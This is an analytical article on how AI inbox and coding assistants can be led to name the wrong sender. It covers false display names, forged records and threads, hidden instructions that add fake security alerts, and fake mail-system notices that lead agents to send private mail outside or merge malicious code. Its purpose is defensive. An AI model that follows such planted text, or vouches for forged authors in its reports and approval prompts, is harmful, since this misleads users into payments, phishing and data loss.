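# AI assistants as impersonation channels, and what sender-authentication standards teach

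## What is an assistant claiming when it says who sent a message?

An inbox assistant is software that uses a large language model to read a person's messages and produce summaries, answers or to-do lists. Most of that output contains attributions, which are the assistant's statements, explicit or implied, about who wrote or sent a piece of text. "Dana wrote to say the supplier has changed banks" is one, and so is a task under the heading "From your manager". Someone who reads the summary instead of the message depends on the attribution much as people used to depend on the sender line at the top of an email.

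The sender field of an email was never strong evidence of who sent it, because the sender fills it in. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current text of one of the main standards against forgery, describes the field as part of a body of data "trivially forged throughout the history of email". Mail operators have since added checks on the domain a message comes from (the part of an address after the @ sign), and phone carriers have built comparable checks for calling numbers. Software can use the results of these checks, but an assistant doesn't necessarily receive or use them.

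### Assistants in today's inboxes

In January 2026, Google announced in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* that AI summaries of long threads would be free for everyone on Gmail, which it said had 3 billion users, starting in the United States and in English. Paying subscribers could also ask questions about their whole inbox. Google's example, which plumber had quoted for a bathroom renovation the year before, asks the assistant to say who sent a quote. On November 10, Google (2026) began extending the thread summaries to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for employers and schools. The summaries are on by default, but a user or an administrator can switch them off. In October, Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Gmail Live was also reaching Workspace users, for now only English speakers in the US. Gmail Live lets people ask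 about their mail by voice, and a spoken answer doesn't show them a sender line.

Microsoft's numbers are smaller but count paying users. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, with average weekly engagement on par with Outlook and Teams. Redmond (2026) put all paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, which would make Copilot's share about 6%. That share has probably grown since July, because Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that daily users rose nearly 50% in a quarter, although Microsoft gave no new total.

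None of these figures measures how many people read their email through an assistant. Gmail's 3 billion users include many who never look at a summary, and a Copilot seat covers spreadsheets and meetings as well as email. But Gmail, at least, now shows summaries by default.

Some assistants also act on messages. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) describes Copilot accepting or declining meeting invitations under standing instructions that can depend on the sender, such as "Always accept meetings from my manager if I am free." Under a rule like that, an attribution triggers an action without anyone reading it first. Copilot can also draft and send an email from a chat window, a feature that Microsoft began offering to early-access customers in March. According to a Microsoft help page, it will archive, delete or move messages, mark them as junk and create inbox rules when a user types a command.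 Gmail's AI Inbox decides which messages to put at the top partly by working out who a user's important contacts are. Google says it does this using the people a user emails often, the people in the contacts list, and relationships inferred from message content, which senders write.

### The Dana Reyes message

One invented case will serve throughout. An employee who pays suppliers at a company called Northgate asks an assistant what needs doing today. Among the items is this: "Dana Reyes wrote to say that a supplier has new bank details. She asks you to update them before Friday's payment run." Dana Reyes is Northgate's finance chief, and her address is dana.reyes@northgate.example. She did not send the message. A criminal sent it from billing@mailhost.example, an account with an outside mail provider, and the email that arrived carried this line:

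`From: "Dana Reyes (dana.reyes@northgate.example)" <billing@mailhost.example>`

The text in quotation marks is the display name, a free-text name that mail programs show beside an address. The From address is the one in angle brackets. The criminal has typed Dana's name and address into the display name.

Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails*, list this trick among the ways to mislead human readers. Sadek and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Your AI Just Got Catphished*, tried it on AI assistants and report that the assistants named the wrong sender. They write for Alice, a company that sells security for AI systems. They also describe a scenario close to Northgate's, in which a finance manager's agent turns a fake request from the chief executive into a task and another agent carries it out.

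### From the sender to the summary

Each piece of information about the sender enters the message at a particular point that someone controls, and several pieces are lost before they reach the employee.

The criminal's mail server begins by giving Northgate's server a delivery address. The sending side chooses this address, and notices of failed delivery go to it. Word to the Wise's *"Friendly From" addresses* (2023) explains that mail servers use this hidden address, not the visible one, to deliver a message. The two usually match in person-to-person mail but often differ in bulk mail. GreenArrow Email, which makes mail-sending software, explains from the underlying standards that the receiving server copies the delivery address into a "Return-Path" line at the top of the message at final delivery. Few readers see that line, so the delivery address is the first piece of sender information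 to be lost.

The From line comes next, and the sender writes it too. Veit and colleagues divide it into a freely chosen display name, a local part (the text before the @ sign) and a domain. The From line is the only sender identifier inside the message that every valid email must contain. Herr and Levine point out that it has always been a target because people use it to tell where a message came from. Forging the address is riskier for the sender than forging the display name. If the criminal had put dana.reyes@northgate.example in the angle brackets, Northgate's server might have caught the forgery and refused the message, but no such check applies to the same text in the display name.

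The sender also writes the body, including any signature block with Dana's job title and phone number. Mail servers treat a signature as ordinary text, though a reader may take it as a sign of who wrote the message.

Northgate's receiving server then adds its own authentication results to the criminal's message, using SPF, DKIM and DMARC. SPF lists the servers permitted to send mail for a domain, DKIM signs the domain's messages, and DMARC ties those checks to the From address. If mailhost.example is a well-run provider, the message correctly passes, because it did come from mailhost.example. The server has no reason to test northgate.example, because that domain appears only in the display name, and Herr and Levine place attacks on the display name outside the scope of DMARC. The message would still arrive even if Northgate published the strictest possible policy for its own domain.

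The receiving server records its findings in a header line called Authentication-Results, which is the most useful entry in the message for attribution because the recipient's side wrote it. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) specifies the line for programs to read, not people, and leaves the makers of those programs to decide what users should see. The line usually has no built-in protection against forgery, so a receiving server must remove any incoming copy that bears its own organisation's name, and a program should rely on the line only when it has grounds to trust the server that wrote it.

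An employee who opened the email in an ordinary mail program might not fare much better than one who used an assistant. Veit and colleagues note that some programs show only the display name when there is one, so the employee would see Dana's address and not the criminal's. Other programs reveal the real address when they find an email address inside the display name, but a forger can get around that by replacing the @ sign with a near-identical character. Veit and colleagues don't measure how often these methods fool anyone. Some mail programs, then, hid the From address before assistants did, though a suspicious reader with the original message open can usually still find it.

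An assistant receives messages through a connector, which is software that fetches them from a mail or chat service. The connector's developer decides which fields to fetch and how to lay them out. According to Sadek and Kuznetsov, the model receives the lines a person would see in a mail program, which give the message's ID, date, sender and recipient, but not the full header. That would leave out both the delivery address and the Authentication-Results line. Their account is a short post from December 2025 about connectors in general, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's as examples. It is weak evidence about how Google or Microsoft supply messages to their own assistants, since one company can run both the mail server and the model.

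The model works from the text the connector supplies, the user's request and the maker's instructions. In the Northgate case, that text still includes the true From address, in angle brackets, next to a name and address that look more relevant. Because a summary has to be short, the model keeps "Dana Reyes" and drops the From address at this last step. The employee then reads a fluent sentence that doesn't distinguish what Northgate's server recorded from what a stranger typed.

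### Four claims in one phrase

"Dana wrote to say" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | In the Northgate case |
|---|---|---|
| The message displayed Dana's name | The sender, who can type anything | True |
| The From line recorded Dana's address | The sender, within limits that depend on the receiving server's checks | False: the From address is billing@mailhost.example |
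| The receiving server authenticated Northgate's domain | Northgate's receiving server | False: any pass belongs to mailhost.example |
| Dana wrote the words | Nothing in an ordinary email | False |

An assistant that repeats the display name is making the first claim, which is true, but the employee will almost certainly think it is making the fourth.

An authenticated domain, one that the receiving server has confirmed as responsible for the message, is much better evidence of who sent it than a name, but it does not identify a person. Herr and Levine state that the checks validate only the domain, not the local part of the address, and that a pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner. If a message from dana.reyes@northgate.example passes, the result shows that the message made authorised use of Northgate's domain. It does not show whether a colleague in another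 department could have sent mail under Dana's address, because that depends on how Northgate runs its own accounts.

Dana may not have written a message that came from her mailbox. Someone else may have her password, or a secretary may write in her name with her permission. Copilot can now draft and send mail at a user's request, so Dana may also have sent a message that a model wrote and she only skimmed. For a change of bank details, whether Dana authorised the request matters more to the employee than who worded it. No header field records authorisation either.

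These distinctions matter to any assistant maker that wants to offer an attribution guarantee, a stated promise about authorship that the maker can test and must answer for. The maker could test the first three claims against the message and the server's records, but the fourth would need evidence from outside the email.

### How the claims come apart

Spoofing means forging the sender information of an email, text or call so that it seems to come from someone else. Herr and Levine use the word only for unauthorised use of the domain in the From address, which excludes the Northgate message. That message is spoofed in the broader sense used here, because the display name is also sender information.

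A lookalike domain, such as northgate-finance.example, is one that somebody registers because it resembles another. Its owner can set up every authentication standard properly, and mail from it will then pass every check for that domain. An assistant that reported "from an authenticated domain" would be right, but the employee might be no safer.

When an account is compromised, the criminal controls Dana's real mailbox. The name, address and domain are all genuine, and only the claim that Dana sent the message is false. Any person or software that relies on the message header alone will get this case wrong.

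Criminals often use these methods for business email compromise, a fraud in which they pose as a colleague or supplier by email, usually to redirect a payment. Despite the name, it does not require a break-in. The Northgate message is an attempt at this fraud, and the criminal needed only an account with a mail provider.

Prompt injection is text, placed in material that an AI system reads, that makes the system behave as the text's author wants. Google warns Workspace users that it can arrive in content other people share with them, and explains that Gemini may decline to summarise a set of emails when one of them contains malicious content. An attacker can easily combine prompt injection with a false display name. Sadek and Kuznetsov report that in the few trials where a model noticed the odd sender line, an instruction in the email to ignore the headers was enough to get around this.

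## How can an assistant be made to name the wrong sender?

Researchers have shown that an attacker can make an assistant name the wrong sender by using a false display name, writing body text that imitates a separate message, or including a fake earlier email in what looks like a thread. In all three cases, the model normally still receives the true From address but names the false sender instead. The attacker doesn't need a stolen account, and the email can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks.

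### A display name taken for the person

The Northgate message puts two email addresses in one From line. A mail server has a fixed rule for deciding which one to treat as the sender's address, but a language model works from patterns. In legitimate mail, the display name usually contains the sender's name, so a model that uses it to identify the sender will usually be right.

At Northgate, several patterns point to Dana. To-do lists usually name a person, the address typed next to her name belongs to the employee's own company, and the body carries her signature. The other candidate, billing@mailhost.example, looks like an address an invoicing tool might use to send mail on someone's behalf, so it doesn't stand out as a contradiction. Sadek and Kuznetsov offer a similar explanation, that the model ignores the real domain when it writes the summary because the display name has the expected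 format.

Their evidence is thin. They write that they got the same result every time across several models and connectors, but also that a model noticed the odd display name in a few cases, and these statements don't quite fit together. They published no trial counts or list of models, so nobody can work out a rate from their post. Their employer also has something to sell, and its security chief advises companies in the same post to put a control layer between staff and models. Still, the claim is modest, and anyone with an inbox assistant and a second email account can repeat the test. The evidence is good enough to establish that some assistants made this mistake in late 2025, but it gives little indication of how many did or how often.

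### The forged record

An attacker can also leave the From line accurate and put a forged record in the message body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that such text can pass for a second message from any sender the attacker chooses.

A connector typically passes each email to the model as a record with labelled fields, such as an ID, a sender, a subject and a body. Characters called delimiters mark where a field or a record begins and ends. In JSON, a common format for such records, curly braces enclose a record and quotation marks enclose each label and each piece of text.

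Choi and colleagues sort the contents of these records into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data are what the tool or the mail service generates itself, including the field labels, the message ID and the sender field. Untrusted data are what an outsider can control, such as the subject and the body. They then define the attack formally. Let $I$ be the model's instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which the attacker can only add to $D_U$. The attack succeeds when

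$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T,\ D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\ D_U))$$

where the double bar means that one text contains the other. In words, the model produces almost the same output as it would if the attacker's text had been among the trusted data all along. The more familiar kind of prompt injection has the attacker's text act as part of $I$, so that the model drops the user's task and does the attacker's. A model that accepts a forged record carries on with the user's task, using a false fact.

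The classification is slightly too lenient for email. Choi and colleagues count the sender field as trusted because the mail service fills it in, but the service copies the display name from whatever the sender typed. The original Northgate message works without a forged record because the criminal's text is already in a field that the model has reason to trust.

In a forged-record version, suppose the criminal writes from billing@mailhost.example under the accurate display name "Mailhost Billing". The email starts as a routine notice about an invoice. Further down, the body contains text formatted like another email record, with Dana's name and address as the sender and a request to change the supplier's bank details. The connector delivers a single record, but the model reads it as two, so the employee's to-do list contains a request from Dana even though no header field contained her name.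 An employee who opened the email would see oddly formatted text in a stranger's message, unless the criminal had also hidden that text.

### Why imperfect punctuation works

Software has had a similar problem for decades. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types delimiters, such as quotation marks, into a web form so that a database reads part of the entry as a command. The usual remedy is escaping, in which the program marks each quotation mark in the entry as ordinary text. This works because a parser, the software that reads such formats, follows exact rules and doesn't treat a slightly wrong delimiter as a delimiter.

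A model interprets the data by likelihood, not by an exact rule, so an escaped quotation mark in the right place still looks very much like the edge of a field. When Choi and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, escaped quotation marks fooled the model in 41.8% of cases, curly ones in 43.3%, and dollar signs, which have no role in JSON's structure, in 38.8%. The lowest rate for any substitute they tried was 35.8%.

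Whether the false fields formed a complete record mattered much more. Across six models, complete forgeries succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for incomplete ones. So an attacker needs to know roughly how the connector arranges its records, but doesn't need to reproduce the punctuation. Choi and colleagues assume in their tests that attackers know this arrangement, and argue that the assumption is realistic.

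### How often forged records succeeded

The benchmark behind these figures has 157 test cases. Of these, 112 use JSON data, mostly real records, stripped of personal details, from Google Workspace and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it. The other 45 imitate web pages and involve false buttons rather than false authors. A typical question was "Who wrote the first comment?" Choi and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model's answer gave the value the attacker had planted. They tested models from the second half of 2025, with no added defences.

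| Model | Correct answers with no attack, JSON | Forged record succeeded, JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% |

The differences between models are smaller than they look. All six success rates fit a count out of 67, which suggests that each model faced about 67 attacks on JSON data. If so, the best and worst models are eight cases apart, and GPT-5.2 did worse than OpenAI's smaller model by one. The table is decent evidence that all three companies' models shared the weakness, but it offers little basis for choosing among them.

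The 31.3–43.3% range covers all 112 JSON cases, and only 15 of those are emails, where the target is the sender or the subject. Another 57 are GitHub comments and issues (public reports of problems), where the target could be the author. The remaining 40 concern calendars, stored files and reviews of academic papers. Choi and colleagues don't break the results down by field, so the rate for sender names alone could be much higher or lower.

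Some connectors present messages as plain text, with a line naming the sender above each body and no escaping to stop an attacker from forging that line. The benchmark's closest case is its web-page data, where the attacker could use genuine delimiters and succeeded between 33.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Plain-text email and chat may well be easier to forge than JSON, but these tests did not measure that.

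Choi and colleagues also ran the attack on a complete agent (a model that can use tools) in a simulated office with email, chat, banking and travel booking. With GPT-5.2 and no added defences, 49.1% of 108 forged-record attacks succeeded. On the same system, only 0.2% of 935 attacks that planted instructions succeeded. That comparison probably overstates the model's resistance to instructions, because those attacks came from a benchmark published in 2024, while the forged records were new. Even so, the model's resistance to planted instructions clearly did not extend to planted facts. Some added defences lowered the forged-record rate, but they reduced the agent's usefulness to varying degrees.

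### Confirmed cases in ChatGPT, Claude and Slack

The attack also worked on commercial products. Choi and colleagues connected ChatGPT and Claude to email and sent a message whose body contained a false email record in a third party's name. When asked who had sent the message, both assistants named the third party. This closely matches the forged-record version of the Northgate case. Choi and colleagues gave no count of attempts, so the result shows that the error was possible in both products but not how often it happens.

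In a test on the workplace chat service Slack, an ordinary member of the workspace posted a message that contained a fake second message, with sensitive content, under the name of the channel's administrator. When a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to summarise the channel, it attributed the sensitive content to the administrator. A check like email's domain checks would not have helped, because the attacker posted from a legitimate account. At Northgate, a junior employee or a contractor with access to the finance channel could use the same method to make an assistant attribute a false message to Dana.

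Choi and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the companies before submitting their paper, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them.

### The false maintainer

Choi and colleagues' most instructive case took place on GitHub. Anyone can comment on an issue in a public project, so a sensible developer takes fixes only from a maintainer, one of the people who run the project. The researchers had a user tell three programming agents to do the same: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

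Without an attack, the precaution worked. The agent fetched the comments with each author's name and role, and it refused to run a command from an outsider. The attacker then posted a comment whose body contained a fake second comment, under a maintainer's name and role, that recommended a command to install a malicious package. All three agents were vulnerable because they applied the user's rule about authorship to the fake author.

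By default, all three also ask the user for approval before running a command. In the Claude Code example, the approval dialog described the action as installing the package "as suggested by maintainer". The agent had written that description based on its misreading of the comments. The user saw the false attribution twice, in the agent's account of its work and in the dialog meant to catch mistakes, and both relied on the forged comment.

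The same thing could easily happen with a payment. If Northgate's assistant displays "Update the supplier's bank details, as requested by Dana Reyes?", the employee is being asked to approve a sentence that the attacker helped to write. A confirmation step protects the employee only if it shows something the attacker couldn't influence, such as the address the mail server recorded.

A forged record can also impersonate one of the agent's own tools. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues submitted a malicious change to a project's code, with a description that included a false record of the agent having already fetched the code and found something harmless. When asked to review the change and merge it if it looked good, the same three agents accepted the record and merged the code without reading it. An inbox assistant that used a tool to look up a sender's authentication results might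 face the same problem, because an email body could include a fake tool result.

### The forged thread

An attacker who knows nothing about connectors can forge an email thread instead. When people reply to an email, their mail program usually copies the earlier message into the body, under a few lines that give its sender, recipient, date and subject. In a forged thread, the attacker writes those lines and the text below them for a message that nobody sent.

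Forcepoint, a security company that sells email filtering, ran two experiments on this. In August 2026 its researcher Ben Gibney began with hidden text. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes how he built a summariser for Microsoft's Outlook mail program that joined an email's headers and body into a single string of text and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The only standing instruction was to summarise the email. He then prepared two versions of a message about a supplier review. They looked nearly identical in Outlook, but one contained an invisible passage with a different date and invoice amount, and an instruction to use those and not mention the change. Of the 1,009 characters the model received from that version, 472 were hidden text.

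Gibney fixed his measures of success before running each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount of €46,200 and the false date, and none of the summaries of the clean email did. The summaries of the altered email also left out a person's name and a deadline from the visible text, which every summary of the clean email included. No summary mentioned conflicting facts, so a reader had no reason to open the original. Gibney pointed out that the experiment couldn't show whether the invisible text or the instruction would have worked alone, because the altered email combined them.

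Gibney's second experiment, in September, separated them. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he made six test emails, with the forged text in plain view, after 30 blank lines, or hidden. According to a Japanese trade report, *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), he tested each presentation once with an explicit instruction to the AI and once without, and ran each email ten times. The genuine part of the email mentioned an unpaid invoice for €8,650. The forged part looked like a second message in the thread, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject lines, and gave the amount as €46,200.

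The false amount and a false date appeared in all 60 summaries. For ten of them, the forged message was visible and contained no instruction, so searching for invisible text or suspicious commands would not have caught it. According to 三村, Forcepoint says the false header lines had the same effect as an instruction because they signalled to the model which information was newer.

In every version of the email that contained an instruction, the summaries left out all four correct facts that Gibney was tracking. Without an instruction, 30 blank lines were enough to remove half of the correct information. Blank lines also hide text from people, who tend to stop reading where a message seems to end. Criminals had already exploited this habit. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes warnings about attacks, described a phishing email that hid an old reply chain below 119 empty paragraphs.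 A careful recipient might have noticed only that the scrollbar suggested a much longer message.

### What 60 out of 60 is worth

The perfect score over 60 runs in the September test is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs were independent. In both experiments, Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero. Repeated runs on the same email then tend to give very similar results, so the test is closer to six observations than to 60. The six emails were also variations on one message, read in one mail program with one screen layout.

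The summariser had no guardrails either, and Gibney called his August design the most vulnerable way to build such a system. Commercial assistants may separate headers from the body or warn the model about untrusted text, but neither experiment tested a commercial assistant. The September result is therefore narrower, but it does show that a model can adopt a false message from a thread that contains no hidden text or commands.

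Both experiments are also about false content more than false authors. Gibney and 三村 report outcomes for amounts, dates and missing facts, but not how often a summary credited the forged message to its false sender. A summary that gives the wrong invoice amount and names nobody misleads its reader without explicitly attributing anything to the wrong sender.

At Northgate the two errors would probably occur together. Suppose the criminal writes from mailhost.example to ask when a payment will go out and adds, below the question, what looks like an earlier email from Dana approving the supplier's new bank details. A summary might then read, "Dana approved the new account on Tuesday, and the supplier is asking when you will pay." The question is a fair account of what the criminal wrote, but Dana's approval is invented, and the summary states both in the same tone.

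This version is harder to detect in principle than the forged record. A false JSON record looks out of place in an email, but quoted messages are normal, and an honest sender can edit or shorten the quoted part before replying. Nothing in the text distinguishes a faithful copy of Dana's words from a made-up one. The receiving server's checks cover the email that arrived and provide no separate evidence about any older message quoted in it. An assistant could compare the quotation with the original if it had access to a mailbox that should contain it, but not if it can read only the new email.

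Criminals are already combining these methods. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, asked for payment of invoices of around $88,000. They used the names of the target company's own founders or chief executives as display names, included fabricated reply chains, and carried hidden instructions for any AI system that read them. Criminals have long used false display names and reply chains to fool people, so only the hidden instructions show that these emails were also aimed at assistants. The campaign shows that someone thought the attack was worth trying, but it isn't evidence that the attack worked.

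### Mistakes with no attacker

An assistant could also name the wrong person when nobody is trying to deceive it. None of these experiments was designed to measure such errors, and their figures provide only indirect evidence about them.

The closest figures are in the column of correct answers in the table above. With no attack, the six models got between 81.2% and 84.8% of the JSON questions right, so they failed on roughly one in six. The questions also asked for file IDs, start times, average scores and the number of events in a list, so this failure rate is not the rate at which assistants misname senders. Models can be bad at counting but still read names well. Choi and colleagues also scored the answers by matching text against an expected value, which can mark down a correct answer in an unexpected form.

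Other results from the same work and from Forcepoint are more encouraging. The programming agents generally distinguished maintainers from outsiders when nobody had forged a comment. All ten of Gibney's clean summaries included the name he was looking for. However, they came from one short email at temperature zero, and including a name is easier than connecting it to the right statement.

Naming the right sender should be harder in long threads. Suppose Dana forwards a supplier's request for new bank details with the comment "Is this genuine?" A model that merges the two messages might report that Dana made the request, when she was questioning it. Shared mailboxes cause a similar problem, because several people write from one address and only the signature tells them apart. In meetings, the transcription software often has to identify the speakers before a language model receives the text,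 so a summary can name the wrong speaker even when it matches the transcript.

The forwarded email could harm Northgate's employee as much as the forged one, but an assistant's maker would need to handle it differently. Removing suspicious text doesn't help when nothing in the thread is deceptive, and tests that only simulate attacks would miss the error. To promise correct attributions, a maker would have to measure how often the assistant names the wrong sender both with and without an attack, using the kind of mail its customers receive.

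## How can a stranger's words come out in a trusted voice?

Counting wrongly named senders would miss some attacks, because an attacker doesn't need to use a false name. Suppose the summary of a routine email ends with the line "Action required: we noticed an unusual sign-in to your account." The line names no author, but the Northgate employee will probably assume that the mail platform wrote it. This implicit attribution is wrong if a stranger supplied the line. Researchers have inserted their own words into assistants' summaries, into text that an agent treated as a notice from the mail system, and into email that a company sent from its real support address.

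### Security warnings inside the summary

A model that summarises an email usually returns one continuous text, and the mail program displays all of it in the same panel and style. If the email contains an instruction to end the summary with a particular warning, and the model follows it, the warning looks just like the summary above it.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a case in Gmail that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of security flaws in AI systems. The sender wrote an instruction to Gemini in white text on a white background, so the recipient saw only an ordinary message. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a phishing warning that looked as if it came from Google. Such a warning could send people to a malicious link or a scam phone number (Johnivan, 2025, *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email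 Summaries*).

Google already had a defence against the first of these. A month earlier, Google (2025) had said that Gemini replaces an unsafe web address in a thread summary with the words "suspicious link removed". That wouldn't stop a warning that gave a phone number. Google's other controls included models that detect malicious prompts and standing reminders to Gemini to stick to the user's task. But Johnivan noted that some of the safeguards were not yet fully in place that July, and Google said more would follow in the coming months. Neither Google nor 0DIN had seen a verified report of anyone using the trick on real Gemini users.

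Microsoft's Copilot had the same weakness. The security company Permiso reported it to Microsoft in January 2026 and published its findings in March. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways to get a summary: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. A short, obvious instruction made Copilot refuse to summarise the email. Results were less predictable when the researchers put the instruction in a longer, more natural message. The Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included pieces of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, and Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary followed by the attacker's addition.

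In the most realistic demonstration, the addition was a security alert with a link. All three of these features are called Copilot, so an employee who knows that one of them once blocked a suspicious email might reasonably expect the other two to do the same.

In one of Permiso's tests, the email's hidden text also led Copilot to look up the user's recent Teams messages and put some of what it found into the link inside the fake alert. Clicking the link would have sent that text to the attacker. Permiso doesn't claim this would always steal data, because that depends on the user's permissions and the employer's other controls. Still, an assistant that can search a whole workplace can give an attacker details an outsider wouldn't have.

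Permiso gave no trial counts, so its comparison of the three features is only a rough guide. The flaw is well established, because Microsoft reproduced it five days after the report. Microsoft traced the problem partly to how some mail programs displayed text and handled links. It finished rolling out its patches on March 11, 47 days after the report, and then published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Permiso reported no tests after the patch.

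The attack also works without an email. In Permiso's *ChatGPhish* (May 2026), the attacker's text was on a web page, and the user asked ChatGPT to summarise the page from Firefox. ChatGPT gave a real summary, then added a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a working link. Nothing indicated that the link had come from the page. The researchers got the same result with a GitHub project page and an ordinary web page they hosted themselves.

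ChatGPT's interface made the problem worse by loading images whose addresses came from the summarised page. In one version of the attack, the image was a QR code, which people scan with a phone, bypassing any link checks on their computer. In another, loading the image gave the attacker's server the user's internet address and the time ChatGPT produced the answer. A criminal could use that to learn that a particular target had read the page.

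OpenAI's response was much less conclusive than Microsoft's. It marked Permiso's first report as not reproducible. After Permiso sent a more detailed version, OpenAI classified it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from this timeline that OpenAI didn't appear to have fixed the problem. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published, which suggests that the flaw was real and that OpenAI couldn't reproduce it at first because the report lacked instructions.

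### Notices that the mail system never sent

Fake security alerts target the person reading the summary. An attacker can also target the assistant, with a fake notice that looks like a technical message from the mail system, such as a report that the mailbox is full or that a delivery has failed. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when an agent with permission to search, send and delete email reads such a notice inside an ordinary message.

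The attacker's email describes a technical fault, gives a plausible rule for handling such faults, and then proposes a remedy. The remedy is whatever the attacker wants, such as deleting old messages or sending a private one to an outside address for "analysis". An agent that would refuse a plain request to forward private mail may agree if the request is presented as a repair.

Wu and colleagues describe the agent's choice of action at step $t$, slightly simplified, as

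$$a_t = \pi(P, I, M_t, E_t, \Omega), \qquad E_t = \Phi(P, I, M_t, \Omega)$$

Here $P$ is the maker's standing instructions, $I$ is the user's request, $M_t$ is the mail the agent has read so far, $\Omega$ is the set of tools it can use, and $E_t$ is the model's understanding of the mailbox's condition. The attacker can only add text to $M_t$, but the model infers $E_t$ from that text rather than getting it from the mail server, so a stranger's email can change both. The model can be misled about who wrote something by a forged record, or about the state of the system it is operating by a forged status notice.

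For the main experiment, the researchers built email agents with four software toolkits and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They set four goals: stealing a private message, sending phishing emails to the victim's contacts, giving the user a false answer, and filling or emptying the mailbox. They judged success by observable results, such as a test message arriving in the attacker's account. They tested each method in 480 trials.

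| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four standard ways of planting an instruction | 4.58% to 8.13% |
| Attack text from a model that knew only the goal | 14.38% |
| The same, in the style of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| Best automated search for effective wording | 33.13% |
| Forged status notice with rule and remedy | 73.54% |
| The same without the forged status | 23.13% |
| The same without the rule and remedy | 40.42% |

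The 73.54% rate is far above those of the standard attacks, but 33.13% is the fairer comparison, because a serious attacker wouldn't rely on the crudest methods. The bottom two rows show that removing the forged status reduced the attack's success far more than removing the rule and remedy, so technical-sounding language was not enough without a sign that something was broken.

All six models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 480 trials used only 120 different attack texts, each tried on all four toolkits, so these figures are less precise than they would be with 480 different texts.

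Two reviewers also read the models' reasoning in all 353 successful attacks and found that the model always treated the forged status as real and as an obstacle to clear before returning to the user's task. That fits Wu and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Nearly a quarter of attacks worked with no forged status, so some of the 353 might have succeeded without it too, even though the model's reasoning mentioned it. In 27 of the 127 failures, the model questioned the forged status, ignored it or didn't accept it as true, and it explicitly refused to act in only 16.

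The researchers then tested 63 working email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. All 63 eventually sent a planted private message to the researchers' account. With Gmail as the mail service, this took 696 attempts for 378 combinations of application and model, so about 54% of attempts worked. In the main experiment, 76.67% of attempts at the same goal had worked. The lower rate protects users little, since an attacker can easily send a second email. But the applications could run on any of six models from different companies, and the result is only indirect evidence about built-in assistants such as Gemini in Gmail.

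Most of the applications made the attacker's work easier by acting without the user's confirmation. Wu and colleagues found that about 90% ran fully automatically, and only six required the user to confirm sensitive operations. Four widely downloaded spam and phishing classifiers also offered little protection. Each caught between 5% and 9.2% of the attack texts, perhaps because the texts contained few of the usual signs of phishing, such as requests for a password.

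Telling the model to be careful made little difference. With general warnings in its instructions, the attack still worked more than 71% of the time, and a specific warning about unverified status claims lowered the rate only to 60.63%. Software that limited the agent's tool use according to the user's task lowered it to 26.67%. The researchers' prototype, which queried the mail server to see whether the claimed fault was real and then checked that the proposed action suited the user's request, stopped all 480 attacks.

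The defence's designers got that perfect score by testing it against the attack they had built it to stop. The principle is still sound, because an agent can check with the mail server whether a mailbox is full instead of trusting a stranger's message. Of the 67 software makers that Wu and colleagues contacted, 22 acknowledged the risk, but the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out.

### Endorsement without an attack

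An assistant can make a false message look trustworthy even when nobody has tried to manipulate it. Apple's iPhone software can summarize notifications with a language model and show the summary beside the icon of the app that sent them. In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about a summary that made it look as if BBC News had reported that a murder suspect in New York had shot himself. The BBC app's real notifications were accurate, but Apple's software introduced the error and presented it as the BBC's news. Apple temporarily suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

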